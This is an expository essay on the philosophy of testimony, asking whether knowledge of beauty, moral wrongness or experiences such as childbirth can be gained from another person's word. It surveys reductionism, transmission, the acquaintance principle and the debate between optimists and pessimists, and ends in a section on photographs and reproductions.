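# The limits of testimony: aesthetic, moral and experiential knowledge at second hand

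## What testimony is and what it can pass on

Philosophers call it testimony when someone makes a claim in speech or writing and the fact that they made it serves as a reason to believe it. Witnesses in court testify in this sense, and so do people who write timetables and textbooks, and a friend on the phone. Nearly everything anyone knows about history, science or distant places comes from testimony. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, ask how another person's word can give knowledge and whether there are subjects on which it cannot.

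A woman tells a friend that the train leaves at nine, that the film at the local cinema is beautiful, and what childbirth, which he has not been through, felt like for her. She is honest and right each time. From the first report he knows when the train leaves, and he can set an alarm by it and tell someone else. From the second he knows that she admired the film, but it is much less clear whether he knows that it is beautiful, and he might feel that he ought to see it before saying so. From the third he may learn a good deal, such as how long the labour lasted and where the pain was worst, and still say that he does not know what childbirth is like.

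The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* uses the example of a taco truck to draw a similar distinction. Nobody disputes that a friend's word can justify believing that the truck is open. It is far less clear that her word alone can justify believing that eating its carne asada is wrong, or that the mural on its side is beautiful.

Philosophers disagree about how broadly to define testimony. C. A. J. Coady, whose 1992 book shaped much of the modern debate, set strict conditions: the statement must be evidence for what the speaker claims, the speaker must be competent to make it, and the audience must need evidence on some open question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics object that a notoriously unreliable man who announces that humans spontaneously combust all the time has still testified, although his word is evidence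 of nothing. For Jennifer Lackey, a statement is testimony if either the speaker reasonably intends it to convey information or the hearer reasonably takes it to do so. A broad definition of this kind, on which someone either offers a statement as a reason for belief or takes it as one, suits this report better. If competence were part of the definition, anyone who doubted that there are competent judges of beauty could rule out aesthetic testimony without an argument.

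### Why believe what people say?

David Hume, in *Of Miracles* (1748), traced all trust in testimony to experience. He thought nothing in the nature of a report ties it to the truth. People believe witnesses and historians, he wrote, "because we are accustomed to find a conformity between them", that is, between testimony and reality. They have learned that people remember fairly well, mostly incline to the truth and feel shame when caught lying. Hume therefore treated the limit on testimony as one of degree. Trust should depend on the number and character of the witnesses, their interest in the matter and the strangeness of what they report. His example is an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost. The prince was wrong, but Hume thought he reasoned justly, because frost resembled nothing in his own experience and he needed very strong testimony before he could accept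 it.

Thomas Reid took the opposite view in *The Philosophy of Reid*, which includes his 1764 *Inquiry*. He argued that human nature contains two matching dispositions, one to speak the truth and one to believe what others say. Even great liars, he said, tell the truth a hundred times for every lie. His main argument comes from children. If trust came from reasoning and experience, it would grow as children grow, and the youngest would be the most sceptical. But children believe everything they are told until they encounter deceit, and experience then teaches them caution. Reid added that asking speakers to promise honesty cannot establish that they are honest, since the promise is only more testimony. Children's early trust is good evidence about where trust comes from but weaker evidence that it is reasonable, because an inborn disposition can still mislead.

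Hume's successors, known as reductionists, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons for thinking the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not themselves rest on testimony. Belief in what people say then reduces to perception, memory and inference, because the hearer hears the words, remembers that such words have usually been true, and concludes that they are true this time. Coady objected that this checking is circular, since we rely on Bill to confirm that Alice speaks the truth, on Carly to confirm that Bill does, and so on until we return to Alice. Most people have also checked very little of what others have told them about medicine or history. Local reductionists avoid these problems by requiring only reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular occasion. But even this requirement may be too strong, since a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel and a three-year-old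 who learns from her parents both seem to gain justified beliefs with almost no such reasons.

Anti-reductionists, who follow Reid, hold that a hearer is entitled to believe what people say unless there is reason for doubt. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, gives the example of a stranger who says that she grew up in Spokane and that its weather is nothing like Seattle's. The hearer has no evidence for or against her honesty. Tyler Burge, the most influential recent anti-reductionist, says that the hearer may take her at her word. He argues that this entitlement rests on reason, not on anyone's track record, because intelligible speech is itself a sign of a rational source. Graham accepts the entitlement but doubts Burge's argument for it, because it may be a contingent fact about human social life that people speak truly in normal conditions.

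Critics often object that anti-reductionism permits gullibility. Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook, apparently written in English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to trust or doubt the notebook, and believing it seems irrational. As a result, several philosophers hold mixed views. Elizabeth Fricker, for example, requires adults, but not young children, to have positive reasons for believing testimony.

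Reductionists and anti-reductionists agree that the hearer can know when the train leaves. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, notes that most philosophers in both camps count testimony as an important source of knowledge and argue mainly about how and when it works. Now suppose that the friend has been an excellent judge of films for years and that her hearer knows it. He has all the evidence of reliability that a reductionist could ask for, and no grounds for the doubts that would trouble an anti-reductionist. By either standard, he should come away knowing that the film is beautiful. Anyone who denies that he does must point to some problem other than unreliability.

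### Transmission and the creationist teacher

On a natural picture of successful testimony, knowledge passes from speaker to hearer when the hearer accepts the speaker's word. This is transmission, and it involves two claims. The first is that if the speaker knows something, and the hearer believes it on the speaker's word with no outstanding reason for doubt, then the hearer knows it too. The second is that the hearer can know it on the speaker's word only if the speaker knows it. Defenders of the second claim compare testimony with memory. They argue that a speaker cannot pass on knowledge she lacks, just as nobody can remember what they never knew.

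Lackey's best-known case, which Carter and Nickel quote in full in *On Testimony and Transmission*, challenges the claim that a speaker must know something to pass on knowledge of it. Stella teaches fourth grade and is a devout Christian who has believed in creationism since she was very young. She admits that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her and that her belief rests on faith. But she thinks she has a duty to teach what the evidence best supports, so she consults reliable library books, prepares careful notes and tells her pupils that modern *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. They believe her, and it is hard to deny that they now know it, as pupils in any ordinary biology lesson would. Stella does not believe it, however, and on the usual view nobody knows what they do not believe, so the pupils have learned something from her that she does not know.

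Paul Faulkner replies that the case refutes only a careless wording of the principle. The principle requires that somebody in the chain know, and the biologists whose work lies behind Stella's library books do. Sebastian Kletzl suggests that a teacher in her position is really reporting what the experts say, which Stella does know, just as a lecturer on Plato may drop the words "Plato says" without endorsing every sentence. Robert Audi poses a dilemma. If the pupils rely only on the word of a teacher who would teach whatever the school required, their belief is too much a matter of luck to be knowledge. If they also have reason to think that the school has its teachers teach only truths, they do know, but not by testimony alone. Carter and Nickel answer Audi with Graham's objection that, by this standard, almost nothing children learn in classrooms would count as testimonial knowledge. In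 reply to Kletzl, they point out that pupils in a science lesson take the teacher to be stating facts, and that the teacher knows this and doesn't correct them.

To answer Faulkner, Carter and Nickel describe a chain of testimony in which no speaker believes the result. Three devout physicists accept grants from a religious foundation, expecting to show that a certain particle does not appear under ideal conditions. Its existence would count against a tenet of their faith. One of them observes it and submits the finding to *Nature*; the other two referee the paper, repeat the experiment and confirm the result. All three keep their faith and disbelieve what they have found. Stella, who shares their faith, teaches the result to a high school physics class, and the students seem to know that the particle exists. The case is somewhat far-fetched, since the physicists must carry out and check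 a measurement without coming to believe what it shows. But people do resist their own evidence, and the example contains no contradiction. Burge responds that the chain has the knowledge collectively, as a group of mathematicians may know a long proof that none of them fully grasps alone. Carter and Nickel suspect that this saves the principle only by stipulation. An instrument that prints its reading in plain English can give its user knowledge, and we need not say that the instrument has knowledge too.

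A case of Sanford Goldberg's, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows that the speaker must still contribute something. Wilma has long known Fred to be reliable. One day he invents a story that Barney has spent the whole day at a conference, and by coincidence Barney has. Wilma's belief is reasonable and true, but she does not know it. Fred and Stella both lack knowledge of what they tell their hearers, but Stella's words depend on the evidence, while Fred's do not. If the library books had contained a different account, she would have taught that one. This fits Lackey's conclusion that the reliability of the speaker's statement matters and the speaker's state of mind does not. The strict form of the necessity claim therefore looks false, but a weaker one survives, that the words must be true because of somebody's competent contact with the facts.

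None of this affects the claim about what is enough, which a sceptic about aesthetic or moral testimony has to deny. That claim has counterexamples too. In one of Lackey's, Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin said, whatever the evidence against it. Kevin tells him, truly and with excellent grounds, that he is moving to Brooklyn, but Quinn arguably still does not know it. The fault in this case is Quinn's, but the hearer of the film report may be perfectly careful, so a sceptic must show that the subject matter itself prevents the knowledge from being passed on.

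Even when transmission succeeds, the hearer does not receive everything the speaker has. Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem and tells a friend that it is true. According to the inheritance view, the friend's belief now rests on the proof itself, although he could not write down a line of it. This view runs into difficulty when sources disagree about the details. Suppose one detective has strong evidence that Steph alone stole the curry from a restaurant, and another has strong evidence that Seth alone did. Each tells the owner only that there was exactly one thief. She seems justified in believing them, but if she had inherited their evidence, she would hold two conflicting bodies of evidence. Whether or not the inheritance view is right, the mathematician's friend learns that the theorem is true and cannot say why. This hardly matters for a train time, but it may matter a great deal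 when the worth of a belief lies in seeing why it is true.

### Taking someone's word and using it as evidence

When a friend praises a film, a hearer can take her word for it, which means trusting her, or he can treat the fact that she said it as evidence, as he might treat a barometer reading. A statistician who finds that nine in ten of the films she praises later win prizes can predict a prize for the next one without trusting her about anything, even if she is lying about her reasons.

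Defenders of the assurance view, among them Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman, think that a speaker who tells someone something invites that person to trust her and offers a kind of guarantee. A guarantee has to be given intentionally, whereas a fingerprint is evidence that its owner was in the room even if he left it by accident. They conclude that a guarantee justifies belief in some way other than as evidence. The guarantee also gives the hearer a right to complain if what the speaker told him turns out to be false.

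Lackey's eavesdropper case challenges this view. The friend tells the hearer that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears, unnoticed by either of them. She knows as much about the speaker as the hearer does and is just as good at judging what people say. She has received no guarantee, yet her belief seems exactly as well grounded as his. Hinchman and Moran have since allowed that the speaker must also be reliable, to which Lackey replies that reliability alone then explains why the belief is well grounded. The case is persuasive about who knows that the shop is open. The right of complaint still distinguishes the two listeners, though this difference may belong more to the ethics of conversation than to the theory of knowledge.

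A hearer who knows that he and his friend usually like the same things can infer from her praise of the film that he will probably enjoy it. He is using her words as evidence about his own future pleasure, without accepting her verdict that the film is beautiful. Someone who thinks it wrong to take another person's word on beauty need not object to that inference. A stricter critic denies that her praise gives the hearer any way of knowing that the film is beautiful, and has to explain why the statistician's method works for prizes but not for beauty.

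### Pessimism, optimism and pure deference

Pessimists about testimony in a given domain think it has a defect there that testimony on ordinary factual matters lacks, and optimists deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* apply these labels to both moral and aesthetic testimony. Some of the pessimists listed there hold that such testimony cannot give the hearer knowledge (the unavailability view). Others hold that it can, but that some further norm forbids relying on it (the unusability view).

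The two camps divide most cleanly over pure deference, in which someone who already knows the ordinary facts accepts a verdict on another person's word alone, without hearing the reasons for it. Suppose a man knows how farmers raise and slaughter cattle and how giving up beef would affect him, but cannot decide whether eating it is wrong. If his friend says that it is, and he believes it only because she said so, he is purely deferring to her. If she instead tells him something new about how cattle suffer, and he draws the conclusion himself, he relies on her only for a fact. If she gives him an argument that he follows and finds convincing, he does not rely on her word at all.

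Pure cases are harder to find in aesthetics. Someone who has not seen a film usually lacks many ordinary facts about it, such as how it is lit and how the scenes follow one another, so when he relies on the friend, he lacks both these facts and an aesthetic judgment of his own. A closer parallel is a viewer who has watched the whole film unmoved and now believes it is beautiful because the friend says so.

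To be acquainted with a thing, in the plain sense used here, is to have experienced it oneself, by watching the film, tasting the soup or going through the labour. Someone can be acquainted with a thing and know very little about it. A child may sit through a film and be unable to say what happened in it, while a scholar who has read every review and the shooting script may never have seen a frame. The scholar knows more facts about the film but lacks the child's acquaintance with it. Many pessimists about beauty think a judgement of beauty needs this acquaintance, and they state the requirement as the acquaintance principle: aesthetic judgements must rest on first-hand experience of the object judged.

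## The claim that aesthetic judgement needs first-hand experience

Immanuel Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), describes a young poet who is sure that his poem is beautiful, though his friends and the public disagree. He may go along with popular taste to win recognition, but he still believes that the public is wrong. He abandons his opinion only later, of his own accord, when practice has sharpened his judgement. The poet was probably wrong about the poem, but Kant, who writes that "taste lays claim simply to autonomy", thinks he was right not to defer to the majority.

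Kant then considers a man who sees no beauty in a building that a hundred others praise. The man may pretend to like it, and may even begin to wonder whether he has seen enough buildings to have formed his taste. Kant compares him to someone who sees a wood in the distance where everyone else sees a town, and who starts to doubt his eyes. Other witnesses can settle whether it is a town, but Kant says they can only make the man doubt his judgement of beauty, never convince him that it is wrong. Rules cannot convince him either, just as a guest who is told that he likes every ingredient in a dish still has to taste it.

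Kant thought that whoever calls a flower beautiful lays claim to everyone's agreement. This makes the need for first-hand experience surprising, as it would not be if beauty were a private matter, like a scent that delights one person and gives another a headache. Hopkins (2000), in *Beauty and Testimony*, asks why a speaker's pleasure in a thing should entitle him to demand that everyone agree with him, but not entitle everyone to agree on his word. Hopkins points out that Kant never returns to this question, although he spends much of his book on the absence of other kinds of proof.

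Gorodeisky and Marcus, in *Aesthetic Rationality* (2018), state the difficulty as a conflict between two principles. According to Autonomy, neither universal disagreement nor the word of experts is an adequate ground for making an aesthetic judgement. According to Doubt, either can justify doubts about a judgement one has already made. Outside aesthetics, opinions that give us reason to doubt a judgement can also give us reason to change it. If a visiting ornithologist says that the downy woodpecker on your bird feeder is really a hairy woodpecker, her word gives you a reason both to doubt your identification and to adopt hers. If some contrary opinion can justify doubt about an aesthetic judgement, more of it should be able to justify a change of mind, so anyone who sides with the young poet has to explain why it cannot.

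### Wollheim's principle and its readings

The British philosopher Richard Wollheim named the acquaintance principle in the second edition of *Art and Its Objects* (1980). Judgements of aesthetic value, he wrote, "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects", and people can hardly ever pass them on to each other. He thought moral judgements were different. Wollheim called the principle "well-entrenched" (quoted in Konigsberg 2012, *The Acquaintance Principle*), and evidently saw himself as recording a consensus. Alan Tormey had already said in 1973 that critical judgements must rest on "eye-witness" encounters (cited in Lopes, *Aesthetic Acquaintance*).

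A judgement can satisfy one half of Wollheim's sentence without satisfying the other. The viewer who watched the film unmoved and then took his friend's word for its beauty has had the first-hand experience, but his verdict still rests on her testimony. Hopkins (2006), in *How to Form Aesthetic Belief*, therefore strengthens the principle. To hold an aesthetic belief legitimately, a person must have experienced the object and must grasp, from that experience, that the belief is true.

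What the principle rules out depends on what "judgement" means and how strong "must" is. In the earlier example, a man's friend has told him that the film at the local cinema is beautiful. If the principle is about knowledge, he cannot know from her word that it is. Philip Pettit and Malcolm Budd have discussed the principle in this sense, and Sauchelli's *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics* (2023) defends a qualified version of it as a norm about knowledge. If the principle is about belief, he ought not to believe that the film is beautiful. That might be because he cannot know it, but Hopkins points out that it might also be because a separate rule forbids him to use knowledge he could have had.

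The principle might instead be about appreciation, in which case the man cannot savour the film's beauty until he has seen it. Nobody denies this, and even Aaron Meskin, who defends aesthetic testimony, grants that it can never supply aesthetic experience or artistic appreciation. Dominic Lopes has argued that philosophers have misread the principle and that it was always about an appreciative state. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) points out that Wollheim himself considered several interpretations, at least one of them about knowledge.

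Finally, the principle might mean that the man cannot make an aesthetic judgement of the film at all, whatever he believes about it. Frank Sibley, whose work in the 1950s and 1960s shaped the modern debate, wrote that anyone who thinks aesthetic judgements are possible without aesthetic perception misunderstands what such judgements are. Some readers take this as just a decision about how to use the term "aesthetic judgement". It becomes a substantive claim only if there is an independent way to find out what an aesthetic judgement is.

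Only the claim about knowledge would make beauty a real exception to how we ordinarily learn from other people, and most arguments for the principle are meant to establish that claim.

### No rules lead to a verdict

Sibley (1959), in *Aesthetic Concepts*, distinguished two sorts of remark about works of art. Anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can see that a vase is pale and has thin walls. It takes taste, in the sense of a trained sensitivity, to see that it is delicate. His claim about how the two are related supports an argument for the acquaintance principle:

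1. A thing has its aesthetic qualities because of its non-aesthetic ones. The vase is delicate because of its colour, thickness and shape.
2. No set of non-aesthetic features is enough, in all circumstances, to guarantee an aesthetic quality. Another pale, thin vase may be merely insipid.
3. So nobody can work out by rule, from a non-aesthetic description of a thing, that it is delicate or beautiful.
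4. So whoever wants to know whether it is beautiful must experience it.

Kant had drawn the third conclusion for beauty, and Sibley concluded in *Aesthetic and Non-Aesthetic* (1965) that neither rules nor any mechanical procedure can verify an aesthetic judgement. Some philosophers have proposed rules. Francis Hutcheson, for example, held in the 1720s that beautiful things combine uniformity with variety in the right proportion. Even if he was correct, it may take taste to recognise that proportion, in which case the rule is no use to anyone who lacks taste. Later writers have defended weaker principles, on which a feature merely counts in favour of a work, but these leave the overall verdict open.

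Even if the first three steps are sound, the fourth does not follow, because a verdict that nobody can derive from a description can still be reported by someone who has reached it in another way. The friend has seen the film and judged it for herself. She tells her hearer that it is beautiful, without asking him to deduce this from a list of shots. Hopkins makes this point against Kant, who treats the lack of rules and the failure of testimony as two sides of one peculiarity. Hopkins argues that the absence of proof by principle leaves open whether one person's judgement can give another a reason to share it. If the hearer infers anything, he does so from his friend's honesty and her record as a judge, not from the features of the film. He is in much the same position as the mathematician's friend who learns that a theorem is true without being able to follow the proof.

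To repair the argument, Michael Tanner and Cain Todd have suggested that if no general rule connects beauty with other features, each beautiful thing may be beautiful in its own way. Someone who has not seen the film would then not fully understand the statement that it is beautiful, and nobody can learn from a statement they do not understand. Budd replied by comparing beauty to colour. To understand that a certain door is green, a person may need to have seen green things, but need not have seen that door's exact shade. Similarly, the hearer needs a general grasp of beauty, which he has from other films, but does not need to know in advance what this film's beauty is like. Budd's reply seems right. The hearer does not know the particular way in which the film is beautiful, but his friend told him only that it is beautiful.

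### Unreliable judges

In 2004, Meskin proposed a simpler explanation for the common reluctance to rely on testimony about art, one that needs no special rule for beauty. Testimony gives knowledge only when it comes from a reliable source, and people who talk about art are often unreliable. Some are insincere because they want to appear refined, and many are incompetent because they lack the education needed to judge art well. Testimony about art is therefore, on the whole, a poorer source of knowledge than testimony about train times.

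Meskin argues only that aesthetic testimony is in fact less reliable than other testimony, and he accepts that it could in principle be as good. His argument therefore gives little reason to distrust the friend whose good record her hearer knows. Yet people seem reluctant to accept aesthetic testimony even when they know that the speaker is reliable. In an example from Allan Hazlett, a friend who knows a lot about art says that the Rothko Chapel in Houston is a masterpiece, and many philosophers still think something is amiss if her hearer simply believes it. If the reluctance does persist in such cases, unreliability cannot be the whole explanation. It is also hard to show that people are less reliable about art than about, say, politics or their own health, since that would require some agreed way of finding out who is right about art.

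Rebecca Wallbank has developed this last difficulty into a different argument. She suggests that hearers cannot tell which judges are reliable. Someone who finds that he and a critic keep liking the same films has evidence that they share a taste, but not that the taste is good. But if he cannot check whether their shared taste is accurate, he cannot rely on his own verdict after seeing the film either, and it seems he should suspend judgement about beauty altogether. Melchionne adds that people find it hard to grasp their own aesthetic experience and are often confused about their own tastes. Doubts about reliability therefore do not clearly favour the first-hand judge.

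Hopkins considers how much support another person's word gives to an aesthetic judgement. He imagines that a regular walking companion whose taste in mountains he trusts tells him that the Picos de Europa in northern Spain are beautiful. It would not be irrational for him to plan a holiday there for that reason, so her word must give the judgement some support. Yet it seems odd to him to say that he now knows the mountains are beautiful. If she had told him that the region's flag was a distinctive purple, he would have known that straight away.

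Hopkins finds the same contrast when several witnesses agree. If a police inspector interviews several people who saw a crime, and each thinks, without being certain, that the attacker wore a red top, the inspector can end up with better grounds for believing it than any of them. But if several viewers tentatively find a lush Romantic painting very beautiful, Hopkins thinks that someone who has only heard their reports has, at best, grounds as good as each viewer's. He concludes that knowledge of beauty is not transmitted in the way that knowledge of colour is. A hearer can only treat the speaker's verdict as evidence, weighed by the speaker's past record, and this evidence is usually weak.

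Hopkins's examples show a difference between beauty and colour, since anyone will take a stranger's word for the colour of a flag. But if a verdict on beauty works as evidence, it can be strong evidence when the speaker has a long and good record. The case of the painting is also less clear than that of the red top. If fifty thoughtful viewers each incline to the same verdict, their agreement seems to make it more likely to be right, unless they have all made the same mistake or there is nothing for them to be right about. Hopkins later moved to the unusability view, and accepted that testimony can often make aesthetic knowledge available.

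### Responses instead of beliefs

When viewers call a film beautiful, perhaps there is no fact for them to be right about. Kant held that a judgement of beauty rests on the judge's own pleasure. People who are only told that a film is beautiful get no pleasure from the film itself, so they seem to lack the only basis for judging it.

Hopkins answers with the comparison to colour. The judgement that a flag is purple also rests on someone's response, which is how the flag looks to them. But people learn the colours of flags from each other all the time, so although somebody must have had the response, it need not be the hearer. Insisting that it must be the hearer in the case of beauty repeats the claim that testimony fails without explaining it. It also doesn't help to add that aesthetic pleasure must be free of ulterior interests such as national pride, and that we can't be sure of this in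 other people. We are often unsure of it in ourselves, and a careful friend can say that she has examined her motives.

Expressivists go further than Kant. On the simplest version of their view, "the film is beautiful" expresses the speaker's liking for the film, much as a cheer does, and does not describe it. Like a cheer, the remark is neither true nor false, so it gives the hearer nothing to know. Meskin objects that if there is no truth about the film's beauty, the friend who has seen it does not know that it is beautiful either, and the contrast between first-hand and second-hand judgement disappears. The same objection applies to an error theory, on which all claims about beauty are false.

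Contemporary expressivists have found ways to speak of truth and knowledge in aesthetics and ethics while still holding that the underlying state of mind is an attitude. They can therefore say that a friend knows a film is beautiful, but then it is unclear why she cannot pass that knowledge on. Allan Gibbard, a leading expressivist about ethics, holds that when someone else finds a norm credible in the right conditions, this counts in favour of accepting it oneself. An expressivist who wants to rule out aesthetic testimony needs to keep enough of the ordinary notion of truth to make sense of argument about art, but not so much that it allows testimony too.

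Relativists face a similar problem. If beauty is relative to a person's sensibility, it makes sense to distrust the verdict of a stranger who may not share one's own. But someone who does share it should be an excellent guide, and defenders of the acquaintance principle do not want to make an exception for like-minded friends. Gorodeisky and Marcus add that relativists misdescribe doubt. When people with quite different sensibilities disagree with a viewer, he may wonder whether his own sensibility is any good, and so doubt his judgement.

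### Judgement as appreciation

Gorodeisky and Marcus keep the expressivist idea that an aesthetic judgement is a feeling, but they think this feeling can be right or wrong about its object. In their view, an aesthetic judgement is appreciation, which means liking a thing because of the features that make it worth liking. If someone says that *North by Northwest* is excellent and a companion asks why, it would be strange to answer that the critic Manohla Dargis thinks so. Her opinion may be very good evidence that the film is excellent, but the companion is asking what the speaker liked about it, such as the acting or the direction.

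Not every liking counts as aesthetic appreciation. Someone who appreciates a film thinks that people who dislike it are missing something, because the film seems to deserve everyone's enjoyment. Someone who enjoys sleet in the face because it recalls happy days in Pittsburgh doesn't think this about people who hate sleet. The liking must also be for the thing itself and not for its usefulness. For example, an owner who is delighted with a figurine of Jar Jar Binks, the *Star Wars* character, because its head makes a perfect pipe cleaner is not appreciating it aesthetically.

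They argue for this view from the conflict between Autonomy and Doubt. Treating aesthetic judgements as ordinary beliefs explains Doubt but not Autonomy, because beliefs in general can rest on other people's word. Treating them as mere expressions of liking explains Autonomy, since a critic's verdict cannot give anyone a feeling, but not Doubt, since other people's different feelings would be no reason to think one's own mistaken. They argue that appreciation accounts for both. Nobody can take over another person's appreciation, but testimony can support the belief that a film deserves it, and that belief may conflict with what one feels. They compare this conflict to that of an airline passenger who screams that everyone is going to die while knowing that turbulence cannot bring the plane down. Similarly, Kant's young poet could come to believe, on his friends' word, that his poem is bad,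 while still seeing nothing wrong with it when he reads it. The belief would give him a reason to distrust his feeling and read the poem again.

Gorodeisky and Marcus draw their main evidence from the lists of the year's ten best films that critics and film lovers compile and argue over. One person puts *Timbuktu* on her list without having seen it, because it scored well on the review website Rotten Tomatoes. Another fills in his list by throwing darts at the cinema listings. A third sincerely regards *The Human Centipede*, which most people find repellent, as the height of film art. A university department compiling a joint list could justifiably reject the first two ballots, but it would have to count the third, however bad the choice. Gorodeisky and Marcus conclude that the first two voters have made no aesthetic judgements, rather than bad ones.

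Another pair of cases counts against pessimists who think that second-hand aesthetic beliefs violate a norm. Two viewers have seen *Timbuktu* and found it boring, but both are sure that it is a great film because Dargis says so. One leaves it off her list of great films because it bored her, while the other includes it because Dargis knows more about film than she does. Both hold the belief that the pessimist condemns, yet only the second list seems unacceptable. A pessimist may reply that such lists conventionally record personal experience. Gorodeisky and Marcus answer that ordinary conversation about films works the same way, and that people would dismiss anyone who admitted, after debating a film for an hour, that she had never seen it.

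Critics suspect this is a dispute about a word. Everyone agrees that appreciation requires experience, and Meskin thinks philosophers who say that judgement requires it too have confused the two. Hopkins objects that if we may believe on testimony that a film is beautiful, we have in effect given up Autonomy, whatever we call the belief. Gorodeisky and Marcus reply that "aesthetic judgement" refers to whatever state of mind people express when they say "*North by Northwest* is excellent" in a serious discussion of the film, and that the nature of this state is a substantive question. They also point to a difference in how people talk. Someone who has not seen *Timbuktu* can naturally say that it must be a great film, since it is on a friend's list, and the word "must" shows that she is expressing a belief about the film, not appreciation of it.

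The film lists are good evidence that people who discuss art normally expect each other to speak from their own responses. They do not show that the first viewer is wrong to be sure that *Timbuktu* is great, and Gorodeisky and Marcus say explicitly that she is not wrong. Their argument also assumes Autonomy, so it should not persuade anyone who thinks that expert testimony can properly settle an aesthetic question. In *Aesthetic Knowledge*, they argue that aesthetic knowledge has its source in appreciation, as empirical knowledge does in perception. But people regularly learn through testimony what others have perceived, so this claim does not by itself show that only those who have appreciated a work can have aesthetic knowledge of it. Page (2025), in *Aesthetic Communication*, likewise distinguishes whether testimony can give reasons to believe that a thing has an aesthetic property from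 whether it can put the hearer in a position to judge the thing.

### The optimists' case

Optimists argue that people constantly rely on aesthetic testimony, and that much of this reliance seems proper. In his 2008 "modest defense" of aesthetic testimony, Brian Laetz pointed to lost works and past performances. Nobody alive has heard an eighteenth-century singer, but it seems reasonable to believe those who did when they say her singing was beautiful. Laetz also noted that people with mixed feelings about a work often ask what others think before judging it. Meskin added that relying on others seems less odd for natural beauty and the beauty of mathematical proofs than for paintings.

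Pessimists can reply that calling a proof "beautiful" only means that it is simple or economical, so the claim is not really aesthetic. They can also say that some apparent verdicts are reports of reputation. Someone who says that Cleopatra was the most beautiful woman in the ancient world has not compared her with millions of unknown women and probably means that she was famous for her beauty. This reading is plausible for Cleopatra but less so for a mountain range that a friend has just visited. Hopkins suggests instead that the norm against relying on testimony lapses in some circumstances, for instance when a person can neither settle the matter for himself nor remain undecided. This would cover the lost performance but not the mountains, since the person can wait until he has seen them.

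People commonly rely on critics and friends when choosing what to see. This alone proves little against the acquaintance principle, because critics usually give descriptions and reasons as well as verdicts, and because even a weak reason is enough to choose between two unfamiliar novels. Those who accept the principle can also hold that a good critic brings readers to see for themselves that what she says about a work is true, so they need not take her word for it. Hopkins traces this view to Arnold Isenberg, Sibley and Mary Mothersill.

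But people sometimes spend a lot of money and time on the strength of a recommendation. Keren Gorodeisky has argued that this is hard to explain unless they at least come close to knowing that the work is good. She used the point to support the unusability view, though it supports optimism equally well. It is perhaps the best evidence against the claim about knowledge. Someone who crosses a continent to see a building acts as if he has good grounds to believe it is beautiful, even if he also wants to find out for himself. The evidence is not conclusive, since people also travel a long way in the hope of something they are far from sure of.

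Jon Robson's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2022) is the first book on the subject and the fullest defence of optimism. According to its review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Robson identifies two contrasts that a pessimist must defend, one between testimony about beauty and testimony about most other things, and the other between learning about a work's beauty from testimony and learning about it from the work. An optimist needs to reject only one of these contrasts, but Robson rejects both.

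Robson argues first that optimism is the default position. Belief is by its nature subject to a general norm, such as to believe only what is true or what one is in a position to know, and meeting that norm is enough to make a belief permissible. So an extra norm could apply to aesthetic judgements alone only if they were not beliefs. The reviewer finds this argument suspect, because a special class of things can have requirements of its own on top of those for the general class. A licence is enough to drive a car lawfully, but a taxi driver may need a further permit. Robson would have to show that belief does not work like this.

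Robson uses contextualism to explain why cases like that of the Rothko Chapel seem troubling. On this view, how much evidence someone needs before we can say that they "know" something varies with the context. The standard rises when the question matters a great deal, or when the person could easily check for herself. A friend's word may then fall short, but for reasons that would apply equally to a question about train times. The reviewer asks whose context sets the standard. If it is the context of philosophers who care deeply about art, the explanation fails once we imagine ourselves as the hearer, who may care very little. If her belief still seems improper, high stakes cannot be the reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that contextualists must explain why the standard should rise so much more often for beauty than for other subjects. Robson's book has not ended the dispute.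 *Aesthetic Testimony*, a critical review of the book by Carrasco Barranco (2024), still describes pessimism as the prevailing view.

### What ordinary people accept

Much of this debate rests on philosophers' reactions to imagined cases about films and chapels. Alison Hills imagines that the editor of the film magazine *Sight and Sound* tells Evelyn that *Citizen Kane* is one of the greatest films ever made, and says that it would be odd for her to form a confident opinion on his word alone. Pessimists take such reactions as a sign that people tacitly accept their view. Meskin suggests instead that many people are wary of aesthetic testimony because they hold a crude relativism on which beauty is simply a matter of personal taste, a view that nearly all philosophers of art reject. Robson doubts that people are as wary as they suppose. He argues that we are poor judges of where our own aesthetic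 opinions come from, and that psychological evidence suggests we take more of them from others than we like to think.

Experimental philosophers have begun to survey the public instead of relying on their own reactions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, work by James Andow (2019) indicates that ordinary people are more sceptical than most philosophers think appropriate, both about testimony in general and about aesthetic judgement in general. This finding complicates both of the contrasts that Robson attributes to pessimists. If people hesitate to rely on testimony about anything, their hesitation over a friend's praise of a film may have little to do with beauty. And if they also doubt aesthetic judgements based on first-hand experience, some of their doubt about the friend's verdict would remain even after they had seen the film. People could still be more sceptical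 about testimony on beauty than general caution would predict. Showing how much of their reluctance is specific to beauty would require a comparison of matched cases, with the same speaker and the same evidence of her reliability.

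## Proposed exceptions: reproductions, descriptions, inference and conceptual art

Taken literally, the acquaintance principle forbids people who have seen the Taj Mahal only in photographs from calling it beautiful. Few philosophers accept this, and Wollheim himself allowed some exceptions. Later writers have argued about how many exceptions there are, and whether any principle remains once they are all accepted.

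### Pictures and recordings

Someone who knows the Taj Mahal only from photographs has had a visual experience, though not of the building itself, and her verdict that it is beautiful seems legitimate. Hopkins argues that she is not relying on testimony, because a photograph contains no claim about beauty. Two people can disagree about whether the building is beautiful without either thinking the photograph is wrong. She is also not merely reasoning from information in the photograph, since she can enjoy the building's beauty in it. Kendall Walton has argued that people who look at a photograph actually see the thing photographed, which would leave the principle intact. But people also judge buildings and faces from paintings, which Walton's claim does not cover. Hopkins concludes that the principle should be amended to allow pictures.

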